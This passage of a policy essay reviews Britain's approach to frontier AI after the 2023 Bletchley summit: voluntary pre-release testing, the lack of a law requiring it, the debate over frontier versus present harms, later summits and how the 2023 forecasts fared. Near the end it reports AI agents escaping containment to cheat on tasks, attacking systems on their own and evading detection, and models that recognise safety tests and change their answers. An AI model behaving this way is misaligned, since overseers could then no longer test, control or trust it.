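Five months later Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, to a limited group of partners without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, which is hard to reconcile with Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The government pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so such testing had not ended. But Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

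There were grounds for those fears. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. An American official said this was "because they're American companies", and that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Meta had made much the same argument in 2024. The argument was also compatible with the testing statement, which gives each government a role in testing models developed in its own country.

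The Trump administration reversed the decision within weeks. American companies could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that testing before release would continue. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

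### Why there is still no law

Requiring testing by law is the obvious way to make the arrangement more secure. In October 2023 Sunak called it "a point of principle" not to rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A week later, at the summit's closing press conference, reporters asked him whether a non-binding agreement was enough. According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), he answered, "Ultimately, binding requirements will likely be necessary," but he wanted evidence from the institute's testing before he legislated.

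The two remarks are consistent, because both times he argued that governments should understand the technology before they write rules for it. But the second is an admission that the "landmark agreement" was probably a stopgap, and his prepared speech contained nothing like it. One of his partners, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had the same doubt. In the UK government's press release about the agreement, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Marles called voluntary commitments good but warned that they "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

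UKTN (2023) reported that Labour, then in opposition, promised on the last day of the summit to make companies submit new models for independent safety tests before release. Labour came to power in July 2024. That November, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which would give it more power and independence. Companies were still cooperating voluntarily, and Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that the promised legislation would make it easier for the institute to work with more of them.

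Two years later no British law required a company to have a model tested before release. In November 2026 *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models among the gaps in British regulation. The month before, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government had tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would let ministers step in when they chose, but it would not require companies to submit every new frontier model.

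On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for such a rule. He warned in a BBC interview that Britain might lose access to technology developed abroad if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). A company that dislikes a British test could indeed release its model elsewhere first. But Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute that September even though Britain had passed no such law.

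## The choice to focus on frontier risk

Sunak's case for testing models and holding a summit depended on a view of which dangers from AI mattered most. In his Royal Society speech of 26 October, he began with the possibility that AI would make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. He went on to terrorism and then to crime, including cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He ended the list with the "most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity loses control of AI completely. He read out the experts' statement from that spring about the risk of extinction, then said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now".

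Sunak's two positions are consistent, because a small chance of an enormous harm may deserve a government's attention without deserving public alarm. He gave a weaker reason for taking the risk seriously when he said leaders had a responsibility to act because so many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning of it. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), dated the day before the speech, had advised caution about what developers say. It said that many of the experts who expected human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that the need to attract investment was highly likely to influence what industry figures said, in public and in private. Sunak would have done better to cite academics such as Bengio, who had also signed the extinction statement.

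He mentioned bias once, in a list of things the new institute would study, and did not mention the industry's concentration in a few companies. Donelan said more about such problems when she opened the summit. She said some of the risks "do already manifest as harms to people today", and that AI could concentrate unaccountable power in the hands of a few. On the risks whose existence was more contentious, she quoted I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

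### Three papers in three different orders

Sunak called it "highly unusual" for a government to publish its analysis of such risks. The published papers are more balanced than his speech. In the main one, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, officials reversed his order of risks. They started with harms to society, such as unreliable information, lost jobs and bias, then covered misuse and finally loss of control. They explained that removing race and gender from a model's training data does not eliminate bias, because the model can infer both from names and places. They also warned that the cost of training was keeping smaller companies out of the market, and recorded the complaint that talk about losing control of AI "distracts from present harms".

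The intelligence agencies contributed to a second paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. In it, officials judged that digital dangers such as hacking, scams and impersonation were both the most likely to arise by 2025 and likely to do the most harm. They thought terrorists who wanted to use AI for a sophisticated physical attack would still struggle to get the materials. So Sunak's decision to open with weapons was not based on his own government's ranking of the risks.

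Officials in the Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for Annex A, which covered the period up to 2030. They concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, though many experts considered one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off.

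Four of the eight roundtables on the summit's first day were about risks, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises what their chairs took from them. The group on AI in society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, used the strongest language, describing known frontier AI as creating risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The calmer summary from the group on loss of control describes the models of the day as fairly easy to control, because they needed human prompting and usually failed at long plans. But it also raises the possibility of restricting or even pausing some frontier development.

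These summaries are imperfect evidence of what people said in the rooms. The key sentence on loss of control, about the lack of evidence to rule out an existential threat, is almost identical to one in Annex A, which the government had published a week earlier.

### Whether present harms lost out

Critics at the University of Oxford thought the government had chosen the wrong subject. In *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, Brent Mittelstadt objected that the summit defined safety around existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism, ignoring the decade researchers had spent developing technical and legal remedies for the harms of existing AI. He warned against using frontier AI as "an excuse to avoid regulating" harms that were already well known. Lulu Shi gave the example of surveillance, which was already hurting marginalised people.

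John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained of nearly the opposite, that the Bletchley Declaration stretched "safety" until it covered "pretty much all values under the sun". Both men had a point, because Tasioulas was discussing the values listed in the Declaration, while Mittelstadt was writing about the subject the government had chosen for the meeting and what it planned to do next.

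Another Oxford academic, Felipe Thomaz, described Sunak's announcement and the American executive order of 30 October as the result of "an incredibly successful year-long lobbying effort" by the largest AI firms. He said governments would now have to approve products before release, which small competitors could not afford. But Thomaz was wrong about Bletchley, where nobody agreed to any system of government approval. In evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Clifford denied that the companies had captured the government. He said the extra scrutiny fell on a few very large companies, not on the small firms that built products on top of their models. Carissa Véliz's objection is harder to answer. She thought the summit had given too much prominence to technology executives, whose financial interests disqualified them from regulating themselves, and she called Sunak's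 public interview with Elon Musk a mistake.

Clifford and Mian responded to the charge that the summit had neglected present harms. Asked whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, Clifford said, "I think it is a safety risk." He said the taskforce had opened one of the roundtables with a demonstration of bias, in which its researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the user was working class. Mian said the split between people who cared about present risks and those who cared about existential ones was "massively oversold". He said the companies worked on bias too, and that some dangers people called long-term might arrive soon.

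The roundtable summaries partly support the organisers, who did not keep present harms or the concentration of power out of the discussions at Bletchley. Present harms had their own session and came up again in the afternoon, when the national policy group called for action on existing as well as emerging risks. The scientists' group worried about the concentration of power.

But both witnesses weakened their reply in the same session. Clifford said the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and that the questions governments had not settled included whether bias counts as a safety issue. Mian spoke of "non-safety issues" that arise when organisations use AI, which the government was leaving to existing regulators. Bias in choosing tenants or job applicants arises in that way. When Greg Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers it needed against deepfakes,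 with important elections due the next year, Mian did not know and said the department was still considering it.

The government had created a £100 million team to study frontier models before it had checked whether its regulators could cope with the AI already in use. It is less clear that the focus on frontier models delayed the check. In a white paper of March 2023, three months before Sunak announced the summit, ministers had already decided to rely on existing regulators, and a summit about bias might well have left that policy unchanged.

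### The later summits drop "safety"

The MP Aaron Bell asked Clifford whether the next two summits would also be about safety. Clifford said the hosts would decide, but that Britain had pitched the event to them as "the AI safety summit" and they had accepted it on that basis.

South Korea kept only partly to the focus on frontier risk. It called its May 2024 meeting the AI Seoul Summit and put innovation and inclusivity on the agenda alongside safety. Frontier risk still featured prominently in the ministers' statement and in the leading companies' new safety commitments.

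France changed the agenda much more. Its AI Action Summit of February 2025 covered jobs, culture, investment and AI in the public interest as well as trust and governance, and the final statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. India then held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Common Dreams reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hoped more than 80 countries would endorse the closing declaration. In a foreword to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), he had written that for India and other developing countries, safety was closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to computing power and data was essential.

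Clifford's expectation therefore lasted about six months. Later hosts added jobs, inclusion and the interests of poorer countries to the agenda, which was partly a success for Bletchley's critics. But the change also made it harder to use the summits to agree on anything specific about dangerous models.

Britain, now under a Labour government, refused to sign the Paris statement. A government spokesperson said it agreed with much of the text but found it too unclear about global governance and too weak on national security. Some suspected Britain was simply following the United States, which the government denied. The complaint about governance is not very convincing, because the Bletchley Declaration contains so little on the subject. The complaint about security is more believable, because Labour had kept the institute and its focus on dangerous capabilities. Even so, a year later the AI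 minister, Kanishka Narayan, included Paris among the "landmark Summits" whose success he praised in his foreword to Bengio's report.

Three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted the name to reflect its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and he announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that its work would not change, which was plausible because the institute had always spent much of its effort on dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in biology and chemistry.

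Still, the announcement settled the question Clifford had called unanswered. In November 2023 he had told MPs that bias was a safety risk, and Sunak had promised that the institute would explore bias as well as the extreme dangers. Fifteen months later the government publicly dropped bias from the institute's focus. Mittelstadt's objection applies more to the institute in 2025 than to the summit.

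### How the forecasts of 2023 turned out

A government that puts frontier risk first is acting on a prediction that the models will become much more dangerous. Clifford made the most specific forecast. He said companies would release far more expensive models in 2024, probably by the summer, and that these "could be many times more powerful". By his figures, each would cost between $600 million and $6 billion.

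Clifford's prediction was too early. Companies released better models in 2024, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues still put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. They also found that recent gains had come increasingly from refining models after their initial training, and from giving them more computing power to work through a problem, rather than from size alone. Clifford had described a different route to MPs, but he was right that models would become more capable. The leading systems of 2025 reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour.

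The warnings about cyber-attacks were sound and, if anything, too mild. Annex B judged generative AI "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", which on its scale meant a chance of 25 to 35 per cent. That judgement held, but not for long. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, reported that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent had found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Four months later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded against the AI Security Institute's simulated network. In December 2026, OpenAI's models passed what AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *AI safety* called the hardest British cybersecurity test. A simulated network with nobody defending it is easier to break into than a well-guarded real one, but these results are far beyond anything that GPT-4 could do.

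The evidence on biological weapons, the danger that Sunak put first, is less clear. In 2023 officials thought that existing models added little to the risk and that later ones would add more, but that experts disagreed about how much. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out in testing that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. The companies took the danger seriously, but their precautions do not show that a novice could succeed. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still protects people.

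Loss of control is the hardest forecast to judge, because officials said only that they could not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and in February 2026 they judged that current systems were not capable of that. By September Bengio sounded more alarmed. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* reported that AI agents from leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched cyberattacks on their own and tried to avoid detection. He was urging governments to act, and what he described still falls short of his own report's definition. But the roundtable at Bletchley had taken some reassurance from the idea that AI systems could do little without a human prompting them, and the incidents he described removed that reassurance.

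Officials predicted in Annex A that future models might be able to tell whether they were being tested or in real use. This was one of the annex's less noticed predictions, but it has turned out to be important for the government's whole approach. Bengio and colleagues found that this ability had become more common and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. By December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI was reporting that its newer models increasingly detected safety tests and adapted their answers, and the British institute was warning that methods for monitoring models were improving too slowly. Sunak was right to want governments to test frontier models, but the tests have become less reliable as the models have become more dangerous.

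The forecasts do not fully support Sunak's order of priorities. Bengio and colleagues had some of their firmest evidence for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, though they lacked good figures on how common these are. Annex B had expected crimes of this kind to come first, and its ranking has held up better than the one in Sunak's speech.

### A climate panel for AI

Sunak said on 26 October that he wanted to "take inspiration" from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. Clifford used the same comparison in front of MPs, though he said twice that he was wary of it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) described a planned group of academics, led by Bengio and advised by a panel of government nominees. The group would summarise existing research on frontier AI and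 make no policy recommendations.

Bell doubted that 28 countries could agree on a report before it was out of date. Clifford answered that Bengio saw the urgency and had committed to having something ready for the next summit. An interim version came out just before that summit, in Seoul, and the first full edition, now called the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 100 experts worked on it, with an advisory panel drawn from 30 countries, the UN and the EU, among others.

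A shorter update came out in October 2025, and the article that accompanied it, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explained that no single annual report could keep up. A second update followed on 25 November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). Bengio's team has published much faster than the climate panel it was modelled on, which takes years over each of its main assessments.

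Bengio's process is faster than the climate panel's partly because governments have less say. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is laborious but makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. The advisers on Bengio's panel give only technical feedback. He and his writers decide what goes in, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. This makes it easy for a government to withdraw its support. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, although most of the leading AI companies are American, while China remained on the panel.

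The report's scope has also narrowed. The January 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which went beyond the 2023 plan. Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to concentrate on risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities", where the evidence was thinnest. They meant the report to complement the work of the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which looks at AI's wider effects.

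The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI looks more like the "truly global expert panel" Sunak asked for at the Royal Society. Experts from all five UN regions wrote its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, and covered human rights, the economy and child safety as well as security. All 193 UN member states were to discuss AI in Geneva that month with the panel's findings available to them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the meeting as the first of its kind. The panel plans its next annual report for May 2027. Yoshua Bengio is one of its two chairs, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).
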